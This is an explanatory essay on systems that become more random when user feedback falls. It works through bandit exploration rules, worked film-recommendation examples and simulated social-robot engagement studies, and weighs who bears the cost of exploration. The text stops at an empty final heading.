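# Risks of systems that act more randomly when users are unhappy

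## Background: learning from users by trying things

Feedback-triggered exploration is a design for interactive systems that keep learning from users after deployment. When users seem less satisfied, the system acts more randomly so that it may find something they like better. A film service, a voice assistant or a household robot could work this way. The closest published example is a social robot that explores when a person's attention drops, and its designers tested it only in simulation.

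The system learns in a loop. It acts, for instance by showing a film, then reads a feedback signal, a number it treats as a measure of the user's satisfaction, such as a rating, a click or an estimate of attention. It updates its estimates of what works and chooses again. *Explore-Exploit* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes such a loop in production at Facebook. Engineers set what to experiment with, when, on whom, and where to fetch the feedback. A sample configuration limits the experiment to English-language requests and runs it with probability 0.1. In one test, the loop had to find the cut-off score for a personalisation model that would bring the click rate to 0.11. It began by trying the candidate values about equally often and settled within a few days on the one that came closest. Doing this by hand could take an engineer days.

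Such a loop learns from anything that changes the signal, including things its designers didn't intend it to learn from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from that change, and users' feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended.

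### The bandit problem

The usual mathematical model of the loop is the bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has K options and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one option and sees only that option's reward, which is between 0 and 1. Each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the algorithm does not know.

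Take a film service with one slot on its front page and five films, A to E, to put there. The signal is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. After 300 visits the service has this record:

| Film | Times shown | Clicks | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 72 | 0.60 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| D | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |
| E | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence, which here is showing A. Exploration means choosing an action to learn more about it, such as showing E to find out whether ten visits gave a fair picture of it.

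An algorithm that always exploits, choosing whichever option has done best so far, can get stuck on the worse option after early bad luck. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two options. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. The algorithm tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the second option gives 0 on its first try. The algorithm then never tries it again and gets 1/4 less reward per round on average than it could have. This happens because the algorithm sees only the reward of the option it takes. If it saw both rewards in every round, it would soon switch to the second option under the same greedy rule.

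Regret measures losses of this sort. It is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option:

R(T) = T × (average reward of the best option) − (sum of the average rewards of the options actually chosen)

If the estimates in the table were the true averages, showing A all 300 times would have produced 180 clicks in expectation. The actual mix produced 146, so the regret is 34. A deployed system cannot compute its regret because it doesn't know the true averages. Researchers use regret in proofs and simulations, where they fix those averages in advance.

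### Two ways of choosing at random

The ε-greedy rule is the simplest way to force some exploration. With probability 1 − ε, the system takes the option with the highest estimate. With probability ε, called the exploration rate, it picks one of the K options at random, all equally likely. The random pick can also be the option with the highest estimate, so that option's total probability is 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other option's is ε/K.

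Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, grades the options by their estimates. If mᵢ is the estimated value of option i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(β·mᵢ) / [exp(β·m₁) + … + exp(β·m_K)]

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the rule favours the action that looks best. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches pure exploitation. Some papers, such as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014), use a temperature τ = 1/β instead.

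Applied to the five films, the two rules give these probabilities:

| Film | Estimate | ε = 0.1 | β = 20 | ε = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 92% | 86.5% | 60% | 42.9% |
| B | 0.50 | 2% | 11.7% | 10% | 26.0% |
| C | 0.40 | 2% | 1.6% | 10% | 15.8% |
| D | 0.30 | 2% | 0.2% | 10% | 9.6% |
| E | 0.20 | 2% | 0.03% | 10% | 5.8% |

The service can expect about 58 clicks per hundred visits with either ε = 0.1 or β = 20, against 60 for always showing A, but the two settings lead to different mistakes. Under ε-greedy, the worst-looking film appears once in 50 visits, as often as the second best. Under softmax, it appears about three times in 10,000 visits, and when the service doesn't show A, it nearly always shows B. The more random pair of settings yields fewer clicks, 50 and 49 per hundred. It is therefore not enough to describe a design as "more random" without specifying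 the rule that produces the randomness. The choice of rule matters most where the worst option is much worse than a dull film.

### Randomness, exploration and adaptation

Acting more randomly, exploring more and adapting to the user are distinct, though easily confused, and a system can do any one of them without the other two. For example, a service that shuffled its films and never recorded the clicks would act randomly but learn nothing. A service that always showed the film with the highest estimated value, and updated that estimate after every visit, would adapt to its user without any randomness.

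Exploration without randomness is the less familiar case. The upper confidence bound rule, UCB for short, adds to each estimate a bonus for being little tested and takes the option with the highest total. In a common version the total is

mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where t is the number of rounds so far and nᵢ the number of times the system has tried option i. Slivkins reads the first term as exploitation and the second as exploration. For the film service at t = 300, film A scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91, and film E, with only ten showings behind it, scores 0.20 + 1.07 = 1.27. The rule shows E, with certainty. If E went on earning clicks at a rate of 0.2, the service would show it about thirteen times running before A came back. Deliberate exploration can plainly be as tiresome for a user as the random kind. What it buys is efficiency: its worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of T,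 where ε-greedy's guarantee grows with T to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 against 10,000.

Psychologists can measure deliberate and random exploration separately in people. In the Horizon Task, a participant sees a few payouts from two slot machines, sometimes three from one and one from the other, and then gets either one free choice or six. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (2021) reports that when participants have six choices ahead rather than one, they pick the less-known machine more often and their choices become less predictable. Such measurements rely on a model, also used in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026), that adds up the difference in average reward, a bonus for the more informative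 machine, a left–right bias and some noise. The size of the bonus measures deliberate exploration, and the spread of the noise measures random exploration. Because the model separates the two, evidence that people explore when it is useful is not by itself a reason to increase the noise.

### Lowering exploration as learning proceeds

A system's exploration schedule is the rule that sets how much it explores at each moment. The simplest schedule keeps ε constant. At ε = 0.1, the film service loses two clicks per hundred visits for as long as it runs, even once its estimates of the films' click rates are accurate. Regret then grows in proportion to time, as the survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes, whereas a suitable decreasing ε can hold it to logarithmic growth if the designer knows roughly how much the options differ in average reward.

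Foster and Rakhlin show where the right amount comes from. Their bound on the regret of ε-greedy has two parts, up to constants:

εT + √(K·T·log(KT/δ) / ε)

where δ is the small probability with which the guarantee may fail. The first part is the price of the random rounds and the second the price of poor estimates, which shrinks as random rounds bring in data. Setting the two equal gives an ε that falls with the cube root of T. Slivkins gives a round-by-round version, ε = (K ln t / t)^(1/3). For five films that means exploring in about a third of visits after the first thousand, and in about 4% after a million.

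With softmax, the matching practice is to raise β over time, which is hard to do well. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues proved in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) that any steadily rising β is suboptimal. Take two options whose averages differ by Δ. Even if the system knew both averages exactly, β would have to grow about as fast as ln(t)/Δ, or the system would choose the worse option too often. But if β exceeds 2 ln t from the first round on, there are problems in which the system can lock on to the worse option and lose a constant amount per round. These two requirements conflict whenever Δ is below 1/2. The softmax formula uses the estimates but not the number of trials behind them, so it can't distinguish an option that had a few unlucky trials from one that has done badly over many. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fix this by giving each option its own noise, which shrinks as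 trials of that option accumulate. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) still cites both the result and the remedy. Practitioners have not always used a schedule. Kuleshov and Precup kept the temperature fixed in their experiments because earlier tests had found no practical advantage in lowering it.

### When the user's wishes change

All of these guarantees assume that the averages don't change, but they can change when users get bored, have children or finish a series. Foster and Rakhlin don't cover changing environments, though they list them among the things that matter in deployment.

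Suppose the film service's user tires of A, whose true click rate drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Because the service averages over all showings, including the 120 earlier ones, it will take about 40 more showings of A before A's estimate falls below B's. The service could easily adapt faster, without any randomness, by moving each estimate a tenth of the way towards the newest result. Older results then count for less and the service switches to B after about three showings, but the estimates also vary more.

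However, it only gets the service as far as B, and if the user's taste has shifted altogether, the estimates for B, C, D and E are stale as well. Exploration can correct them, but a service that has lowered ε to 0.01 will show any particular one of those films by chance only once in 500 visits on average. Keeping ε high would solve this problem, but it would also show contented users more random films. Feedback-triggered exploration seems to avoid this tradeoff by exploring little while the signal is good and more once it falls.

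The trigger misses some changes in what the user likes. If A keeps its rate of 0.6 while E's rises to 0.8, the signal does not fall, so nothing prompts the service to explore. Bandit theory also supports the design less than one might expect. In the standard rules, exploration depends on the time elapsed, the gaps between options or how well the system has tested each one, but not on the general level of satisfaction. If the user became unhappier with everything and all five estimates fell by 0.2, ε-greedy, softmax and UCB would all choose exactly as before. Making exploration depend on general satisfaction therefore needs a further argument.

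That argument has to deal with who bears the losses. The field's original application was the "ethical" medical trial, which Slivkins describes as gathering useful data while minimising harm to patients. Regret adds up losses over rounds without distinguishing between users, so 34 lost clicks count the same whether they are spread over 300 people or fall on one. A trigger tied to dissatisfaction directs the losses at people who are already having a poor experience. Liu and colleagues warn that exploration in a live product needs extreme care because it can worsen the experience, and *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a limit beyond which more exploration stops helping and may do harm. Bouacida, Pande and Liu (2020), in *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation*, let the loss from exploring a shop's interface vary with the customer,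 explored less where the loss was higher, and cut regret substantially on real retail data. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, treat experiments that a system runs autonomously on people as both an ethical and a computational problem.

A fall in satisfaction suggests that the system's preferred option has stopped working, in which case the system loses little by dropping it for a round. But the fall may also come from a user who has little patience left and could leave after one more bad suggestion. Whether it is a good reason to experiment on that user depends on which of these considerations matters more, and on whether a random choice is the best experiment available.

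## Writing down the schedule: how a fall in feedback becomes randomness

A designer of feedback-triggered exploration has to choose a number to track, something to compare it with, and a formula that turns the difference into ε, β or some other measure of randomness. The choice of comparison has the largest consequences. A level trigger raises exploration while feedback is below a fixed mark, and a change trigger raises it while feedback is below its own recent average. The two may act alike when a user has one bad evening, but they act very differently when a user becomes unhappy and stays that way. One published rule looks like a change trigger but behaves much like a level trigger.

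### Early machines

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four electrically connected units. Each unit had a needle that moved with the currents from the others. While the needle stayed within certain limits, the unit kept its connections. When the needle went outside those limits, a stepping switch replaced the connections with others that Ashby had chosen at random, and it kept stepping until the needles settled. This is a bare level trigger, and the homeostat formed no estimates of which settings worked.

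Vijaykumar Gullapalli's learner of 1990 made the randomness a matter of degree. Its output is a continuous quantity, such as the force with which to push a cart, and it draws that quantity from a bell curve. It learns where to centre the curve and, separately, how much reward r̂ to expect in the present situation, where 1 is the most it can get. Sheppard, Oswald and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Control*, give the width of the curve as

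σ = max((1 − r̂)/5, 0)

An expected reward of 0 gives a search width of 0.2, an expected reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, and the search stops at 1. Williams (1992) pointed out that such a design is attractive because it separates how widely a learner searches from where it searches.

Sheppard and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated pole hinged to a moving cart. It kept the pole up for as many as 100,000 time steps, but the cart drifted and the pole eventually fell, because the learner kept exploring even when it was already doing very well. They then set σ to zero whenever the pole was close to upright. This version balanced the pole for 2 million steps before they stopped the trial. So even a rule that reduces exploration as reward rises may need an explicit condition that stops exploration completely.

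### Comparing feedback with its own past

Gullapalli's formula works only if the designer knows what good feedback looks like. This is often unclear with people, since one user may give everything five stars while another rarely goes above three. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by comparing a learner's recent reward with its longer-term average. They wanted a method that would set β and other quantities without hand-tuning. They also wanted it to keep working when the environment changes, unlike a method that steadily raises β.

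The method applies Gullapalli's idea of learning from small random perturbations to β itself. The learner nudges β up or down at random. If reward is then above its long-term average, β moves in the direction of the nudge, and if reward is below, β moves the other way. A fall in reward therefore doesn't always increase exploration. If it follows a nudge that made the learner more random, the learner becomes less random.

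The robot algorithm dropped this feature. In *Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning*, Khamassi and Tzafestas (2016) use what they call a noiseless version, without the nudges. A follow-up by Khamassi, Velentzas and colleagues (2017), *Active Exploration and Parameterized Reinforcement Learning Applied to a Simulated Human-Robot Interaction*, explains that the noise could destabilize the learning of β. Without the nudges, low reward always means more exploration. The robot's designers assumed that extra randomness would help, whereas the 2003 learner could test whether it did.

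At each step the robot updates a short-term average S and a long-term average L of its reward r:

S ← S + (r − S)/τ₁

L ← L + (S − L)/τ₂

The time constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how slowly each average moves, and τ₂ is the larger. The gap g = S − L is negative when the robot is doing worse than usual. In the 2016 version the gap directly sets two quantities:

β = F(μg) and σ = G(μg)

Here μ is a scaling constant, F is a straight line that stays above zero, and G is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 20. As the gap falls, β falls and σ grows. The robot uses β in the softmax rule to choose among gestures. It then draws how to perform the gesture, for instance how vigorously to move its arm, from a bell curve of width σ.

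Khamassi and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, a drop in average reward can indicate that the task has changed, so that what the robot has learned is out of date. Second, the level of reward means little by itself, because in a task that offers only punishments, average reward is always negative, and a robot that explored whenever it was negative would never stop exploring.

### A user who stays unhappy

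That second reason has a cost, which shows when feedback falls and does not come back. Suppose a user's feedback drops from 8 to 4 for good, and nothing the system tries makes any difference. Let τ₁ = 5 and τ₂ = 50. Treating time as continuous, the gap t steps after the drop is

g(t) = −(40/9) × (e^(−t/50) − e^(−t/5))

The table applies three rules to this case. The change trigger is β = 4 + g, in the style of the 2016 algorithm. The level trigger holds β at 4 while S is at least 6 and lowers it by one for every point S is below 6. An explanation of the third rule, from 2017, follows the table.

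| Steps after the drop | S | L | Gap | β, change trigger | β, level trigger | β, 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 7.9 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 4.3 | 7.4 | −3.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 5.6 | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If two options' estimated values differ by 1, the system picks the one with the higher estimate 98% of the time at β = 4, 88% at β = 2 and 71% at β = 0.9.

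The change trigger reacts quickly and strongly. The gap is deepest, at about −3.1, near step 13. By step 150 it is only about −0.2 and exploration has almost stopped, although the user is as unhappy as before. The gap has shrunk because the system's long-term average has fallen to about the level of the bad feedback, so the system now treats that feedback as normal even though it hasn't found anything better.

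One can calculate in advance how much exploration a change trigger will produce. Each step moves L by g/τ₂, and L has to fall from 8 to 4, so the gaps must add up to −4 × 50 = −200. Doubling either the size of the fall or τ₂ doubles the total. If feedback instead falls evenly from 8 to 4 over a thousand steps, the gap settles at about −0.2 and β never drops below 3.8. The total is nearly the same, but it is spread over so many steps that hardly any choices change. The system would therefore show almost no response to a user who slowly loses interest.

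The level trigger responds to a slow slide as well as a sudden drop, and it keeps β at 2 for as long as feedback stays at 4. This is an advantage if a better option exists, because the system keeps looking for it, but otherwise it makes a poor experience permanently more erratic. The threshold also has to suit each user. With a threshold of 6, the system doesn't explore when a user's feedback falls from 10 to 6.5, but it explores constantly for a user who never rates anything above 5.

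### The rule that accumulates

The 2017 version of the robot algorithm no longer computes β afresh from the gap. It adds the gap to the previous β:

β ← max(0, β + μg + d)

where d is a very small constant that slowly restores exploitation when nothing changes. This may look like a detail of implementation, but it reverses the behaviour in the example. Because each gap equals τ₂ times the latest movement of L, the additions sum to

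β = starting β + μτ₂ × (L − starting L)

as long as β stays above zero and d is negligible. In other words, β becomes a scaled copy of the long-term average. When feedback falls for good, β falls with it and stays down. The last column of the table uses μ = 0.01 and ignores d. β declines more slowly than under the other two rules, then comes to rest at 2, where the level trigger also leaves it. The rule has no fixed mark. Its reference point is wherever the user's feedback was at the start.

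The robot's other source of randomness behaves differently, because in the 2017 version σ still depends only on the current gap. A few hundred steps after a lasting fall in feedback, the robot would choose its gestures more randomly than before but perform each one with its usual precision. A designer who copied both formulas might well expect the two kinds of randomness to rise and fall together.

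The floor at zero causes a further asymmetry. Khamassi and colleagues used μ = 0.25 in a test where every reward was 0 or 1. With the same μ and feedback on a ten-point scale, β would reach zero within ten steps of the drop, making all actions equally likely. If feedback later returned to 8, the rule would raise β from zero to about 50, leaving the system far more rigid than it was before the drop. Rescaling μ to the range of the feedback and capping β would prevent this.

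### The simulated person

The evidence for the algorithm comes from a computer model of a person's attention. The robot has six gestures, each with one adjustable quality on a scale from −100 to 100, and at any moment only one gesture performed in roughly one way is right. The person's engagement runs from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. The right gesture done perfectly closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 10, and a wrong gesture takes away 5% of current engagement. The right gesture done badly also lowers engagement, and by the model's formula "badly" begins about 12 units from the ideal. The robot's reward is

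r = 0.3 × engagement + 0.7 × change in engagement

so it also earns something for winning back a person who is still mostly inattentive.

Khamassi and Tzafestas first ran the robot with fixed exploration. At σ = 20 it could find the right gesture again after a change, but its movements varied so much that engagement never reached 7.5. At σ = 10 engagement reached 10, but the robot failed to find the right gesture when it moved too far away. They then made the task harder by switching the right gesture every 1,000 steps between one at −50 and another at 50, and ran each method ten times. With σ fixed at 19, the best constant value they found, engagement levelled off at about 6. The adaptive rule learned more slowly at first, but then needed only short bursts of exploration after each switch and reached the optimum of 10.

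Engagement plateaus at 6 because a robot with σ = 19 scatters its movements too widely. Even if it always chose the right gesture and had learned the ideal exactly, fewer than half its movements would land within 12 units of the ideal, and by the model's own formulas gains and losses would balance at an engagement of about 6.2. The fixed setting does worse because it explores widely at every step, though the world changes only once in a thousand steps. Any method that widened the search after a switch and then narrowed it again would recover most of the lost engagement, so the result is stronger evidence for exploring in bursts than for this particular trigger.

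A harder problem is that the simulated person fits the trigger's assumption perfectly. Their engagement falls only when the robot's behaviour no longer suits them, and the right behaviour always restores it. They never tire, leave or resent being experimented on. The simulation can therefore show that the rule works when engagement falls because the robot needs to try something else, but not how often that is the reason.

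Khamassi and Tzafestas also compared their rule with one that explores according to how uncertain the robot is about each action, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The Kalman version adapted faster at the beginning, but its uncertainty shrank almost steadily over the run, and it ended up averaging the two conditions and choosing each of the two gestures half the time. The reward-based rule's advantage partly reflects the filter they chose. In *Bridging Computational Neuroscience and Machine Learning on Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Velentzas, Tzafestas and Khamassi tested another Kalman method, in which uncertainty about an option grows again while the system leaves it untried. It kept regret low at every rate of change they simulated.

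### Where the trigger helps and where it misses

The trigger's contribution is easier to see in ordinary bandit problems, which have no simulated person. Khamassi and colleagues used three options over 10,000 rounds. The first gave a reward 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The third also gave a reward 30% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when its rate was 90%. Over 500 runs, the accumulating rule did about as well as a sliding-window version of UCB, which forgets old results. The accumulating rule was the best method from about round 3,500 to round 5,000, when it had found the improved option and almost stopped exploring. It explored so little because, with their settings, a rise in average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 30 to β. After round 5,000, when the options' reward rates were close again, the sliding window did better.

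The rule's parameters came from a search on this same task, while the rival methods used values from an earlier paper, so the comparison somewhat favours the rule. Velentzas and colleagues corrected for this by tuning every method on one intermediate problem and then testing on many others. The two-average rule performed best when changes were rare, around two in 10,000 rounds. It also adapted very well when the best option became the worst, but a version of UCB that discounts old results outperformed it when the worst option became the best. Velentzas and colleagues had predicted that after a long period without changes the rule might never choose an option that has improved, as with film E in the earlier example. To address this, they built a hybrid that keeps the two averages but adds a bonus for uncertain options, and it performed best on average.

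These results suggest that the proper use of a design that responds to unhappy users is to speed up recovery after something the user liked stops working.

### Distraction and poor measurement

In the tests so far, the robot knew the person's engagement exactly, but a real robot would have to estimate it. *Online adaptation to human engagement perturbations in simulated human-robot interaction* (Tsitsimis, Velentzas and colleagues, 2017) added this estimation to a simulation in which a small humanoid robot points at cubes. The less the robot's movement suits the simulated person, the more the person's head turns from side to side. The robot takes five noisy readings of head direction per trial and treats a wide spread as low engagement.

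Averaged over 50 runs, true engagement stayed above 7 when the ideal intensity of movement suddenly doubled, and it rose back above 9 in about 15 trials. Tsitsimis and colleagues then simulated distractions, such as a loud noise or someone entering the room, lasting from one to ten trials. A one-trial distraction lowered engagement by about 1.2 at its worst, and engagement took 1.4 trials after the distraction ended to return to 90% of its maximum. A ten-trial distraction lowered engagement by 4.5, and recovery to the same level took 12.2 trials. The robot always returned to the right behaviour eventually.

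Tsitsimis and colleagues modelled a distraction as a temporary change in what the person wants from the robot, but someone who looks round at a loud noise still wants the same thing as before. In the simulation, the robot can win back attention during the distraction by finding the new ideal. In a real room, there might be no gesture that works, and everything the robot learned during the distraction would be misleading. The recovery times are therefore probably optimistic.

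Measurement noise is the more serious limit. Most of the tests used a noise level of 1 in the head readings, and performance held up reasonably well to about 2. Beyond that, both the robot's movements and the person's engagement strayed further from their best values, and Tsitsimis and colleagues write that the algorithm "fails when uncertainties in human engagement are high". They suggest that the robot could recalibrate when the person looks at an object in a known position, or could ask the person to look at one. Asking is deliberate exploration aimed at the signal itself, and it takes a moment of the user's attention, whereas a burst of random gestures might take much more.

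Two papers from 2018 extended the design, again in simulation. *Robot Fast Adaptation to Changes in Human Engagement* brings together the bandit, engagement and head-direction tests. *Adaptive reinforcement learning with active state-specific exploration for engagement maximization* sets exploration separately for each situation, so that trouble in one part of a task does not make the robot erratic in the others. This is useful for any service with several functions, since a user's annoyance with a music player's suggestions is no reason to randomise its alarm clock. Children took part in a third project, *A framework for robot learning during child-robot interaction* (Khamassi, Chalvatzaki and colleagues, 2018), but the robot followed a preset programme and the learning algorithm ran only in simulation.

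### Relatives that use the machine's own signals

Some schedules resemble feedback-triggered exploration but can only lower ε, never raise it. *RBED* (Maroti, 2019) lowers ε only when the learner's latest reward reaches a target, and then raises the target. In the pole-balancing example, ε starts at 1 and the target at 0, and each success lowers ε by 1/195 and raises the target by one point. Across 20 runs, this solved the task more reliably than shrinking ε by a fixed proportion each time. But the reward controls only how fast exploration declines, so if performance collapses, ε stays where it is.

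Other schedules increase exploration with the size of the prediction error, the difference between the reward a system expected and the one it got. A pleasant surprise then triggers exploration just as a disappointment does, and a user who is predictably miserable triggers none. In the worked example, the first error after the drop is 4 points. If the system moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, the error halves about every seven steps, so this trigger would stop sooner than the two-average rule. *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) widens or narrows the range of a robot's movements according to how much reward the robot expects to earn, which is closer to Gullapalli's approach.

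Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, is a deployed system that becomes more random when its output seems poor. It transcribes audio in segments, trying each first at temperature 0, which means always taking the most likely continuation. The program then checks the text. An average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) below −1 means the model gave its output a low probability. Text that compresses by a factor of more than 2.4 is probably repetitive. In either case, the program tries again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0, until the text passes both checks. It starts the next segment at 0 again.

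Both checks compare a current value with a fixed threshold, and neither involves the user. Whisper also learns nothing from the retries, so the added randomness isn't exploration in the strict sense. It works because choosing the most likely continuation can trap a model in a loop, and a little randomness gets it out. The randomness has a maximum level, and Whisper keeps the last attempt even if it fails the checks, so the program can't keep getting more random while the audio is bad.

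*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes a system with a similar limit. It uses a large language model to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's progress during training. Testing one candidate can take hours. Without guidance, the model may keep refining its best attempt, so a fixed schedule outside the model determines whether each round extends that attempt or starts afresh. The schedule switches to starting afresh after a set number of rounds without a better score, and allows only a limited number of fresh starts before switching back. The trigger is a lack of improvement, since the best score so far can never fall. The exploration is also deliberate, because the model reads the record of past attempts before writing something new. On ten simulated hand-manipulation tasks, the system achieved a success rate 29.9% above the average of the methods it was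 compared with, but that figure reflects all its parts, not just the schedule.

Both of these systems can discard a bad attempt. Whisper's program checks a random transcript before anyone reads it, and a useless reward function wastes only Li and colleagues' computing time. But a robot that tracks a person's attention can learn whether a random gesture was a good idea only by making it in front of that person.

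## Deciding whether unhappy users should get more exploration or less

A fall in feedback may mean that the user's wishes have changed, which makes new information more valuable, or that the user is close to leaving, which makes a bad experience more harmful. Theorists have mostly studied these two situations separately, and their results support more exploration in the first and less in the second. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the fall means and what the user will do next.

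### Restarting after a change

The case for more exploration is clearest in bandit problems where the average rewards stay constant for a while and then jump. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, attach a change detector to every option. When a detector raises an alarm, the algorithm discards that option's old results and learns about it afresh. One of their detectors is a version of CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a method from the 1950s. It works as follows:

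1. Average the option's first M results to get a reference value û.
2. Choose a margin w, so that the detector ignores small differences from û.
3. After each later result y, update two running totals, neither of which can fall below zero:

   G⁺ ← max(0, G⁺ + y − û − w)

   G⁻ ← max(0, G⁻ + û − y − w)

4. Raise an alarm when either total reaches a threshold h.

G⁺ grows when results improve and G⁻ grows when they get worse. Take film A from the earlier example, with û = 0.6 and w = 0.1. Each showing without a click adds 0.5 to G⁻, and each click takes 0.5 away. While the true click rate is 0.6, clicks are more common than misses, so G⁻ keeps returning to zero. If the rate drops to 0.2, G⁻ climbs by about 0.3 per showing. The threshold determines how long the alarm takes and how often G⁻ sets it off by mistake:

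| Threshold h | Average showings from the drop to the alarm | Average showings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 126 |
| 5 | 16 | 800 |
| 10 | 33 | 50,000 |

Doubling h from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about sixty times rarer.

After an alarm, the algorithm erases A's record and leaves the estimates for B to E unchanged. It still chooses options by UCB, not at random, so A gets the large bonus for little-tested options again and the service shows it several more times before dropping it. The user, who has just lost interest in A, may not welcome this. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) describes a restart that clears every option's results after an alarm and works with any detector and any bandit algorithm. Clearing everything suits a user whose taste has changed altogether, but it throws away good estimates if only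 one film has lost its appeal.

Both methods need some exploration even when nothing seems wrong, because they can't detect a change in an option the system never tries. Liu, Lee and Shroff set aside a fixed share ρ of rounds for options drawn at random. The 2025 procedure tries the options in turn at regular intervals. With five films and a share of 0.1, each film gets one forced showing in every 50 visits. This would eventually reveal an improvement in film E, but happy users see the forced showings too. Change detection therefore supports keeping a constant low level of exploration and adding a burst after an alarm.

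Liu, Lee and Shroff also prove a limit on how often their algorithm plays a worse option. Over T rounds with K options, the expected number of such plays for any one option is at most

(C + F) × (4 ln T / Δ² + π²/3) + π²/3 + C × D + ρT/K

Here C is the number of real changes, F the expected number of false alarms, D the average delay before an alarm, and Δ the smallest gap between this option and the best one. In the first term, a false alarm counts the same as a real change, because the algorithm has to relearn the option either way. With well-chosen settings, total regret grows roughly with the square root of C × T.

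The proof requires the changes to be far enough apart for the algorithm to learn between them. Each change must also exceed a known minimum size, and every result must be a yes or a no. A more important limitation for a system with users is that the model doesn't let anyone leave. The user stays for all T rounds whatever the algorithm shows, so showing a bad film loses at most one click. The tests on Yahoo! click data, in which these algorithms had lower regret than the older methods, don't account for users leaving either.

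### Random search by discontented players

Change detectors respond to a drop with deliberate exploration. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, gives a reason for responding at random instead. He considers people whose choices affect each other but who don't know the rules of the game or what the others are doing. Commuters are an example, because each one's travel time depends on the routes they all choose.

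In Young's rule, each player remembers a usual action and its expected payoff, and is in one of four moods. For example, a *content* commuter takes the usual route, occasionally tries another, and switches only if the new one is faster. If the usual route is slower one day because other people have changed theirs, the commuter becomes *watchful* and takes it again. If it is still slow, the commuter becomes *discontent*. If the usual route is unexpectedly faster, the commuter becomes *hopeful*, and if it is still faster the next day, the commuter becomes content again and expects the better time from then on.

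A discontented commuter picks a route at random every day. After each trip, the commuter has some chance of becoming content again, and if that happens, the latest route and its travel time become the new standard. Young writes that it is natural for this chance to be higher after a good trip, but the proof doesn't need that. The chance only has to stay clear of 0 and 1, so a discontented commuter may settle for a mediocre route or keep searching after finding a good one.

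Young proves that if everyone follows this rule and content players experiment rarely enough, the players spend almost all their time in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The game must have such an equilibrium in fixed actions, and every group of players must be able to affect somebody outside it. A single successful experiment can move the players out of a situation that isn't an equilibrium, but leaving an equilibrium for more than a moment takes at least two experiments at about the same time. If each has a probability of 1 in 100, the pair has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the players stay in equilibria far longer than elsewhere. The random search by discontented players helps the group reach an equilibrium from any starting point. An earlier rule, in which players only experiment now and then and keep what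 works, has this guarantee for a narrower class of games.

This argument supports acting randomly when dissatisfied, but it applies to a different situation. The discontented commuter endures any bad routes tried while searching for a better one, whereas in feedback-triggered exploration the system searches and the user endures the bad results. Nobody in Young's model can stop playing, and the theorem describes only the long run, so it doesn't limit how bad outcomes can be during the search. An equilibrium may also leave every player worse off than some other combination of actions would.

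Young did not intend the rule to describe real behaviour, but reported in a later talk abstract that laboratory experiments support its basic features. The participants in those experiments knew nothing about the game and could not see what others did.

The rule's watchful period, before the random search begins, is still useful to designers. In Young's model, payoffs depend only on what the players do, so a drop always has a cause, and waiting one period is enough to see whether it lasts. User feedback is noisier. If a user likes 90% of what a service shows, two dislikes in a row will happen by chance about once in every hundred items. A designer who copied the rule would need a longer wait, which the proof allows.

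### When a bad experience can end the visit

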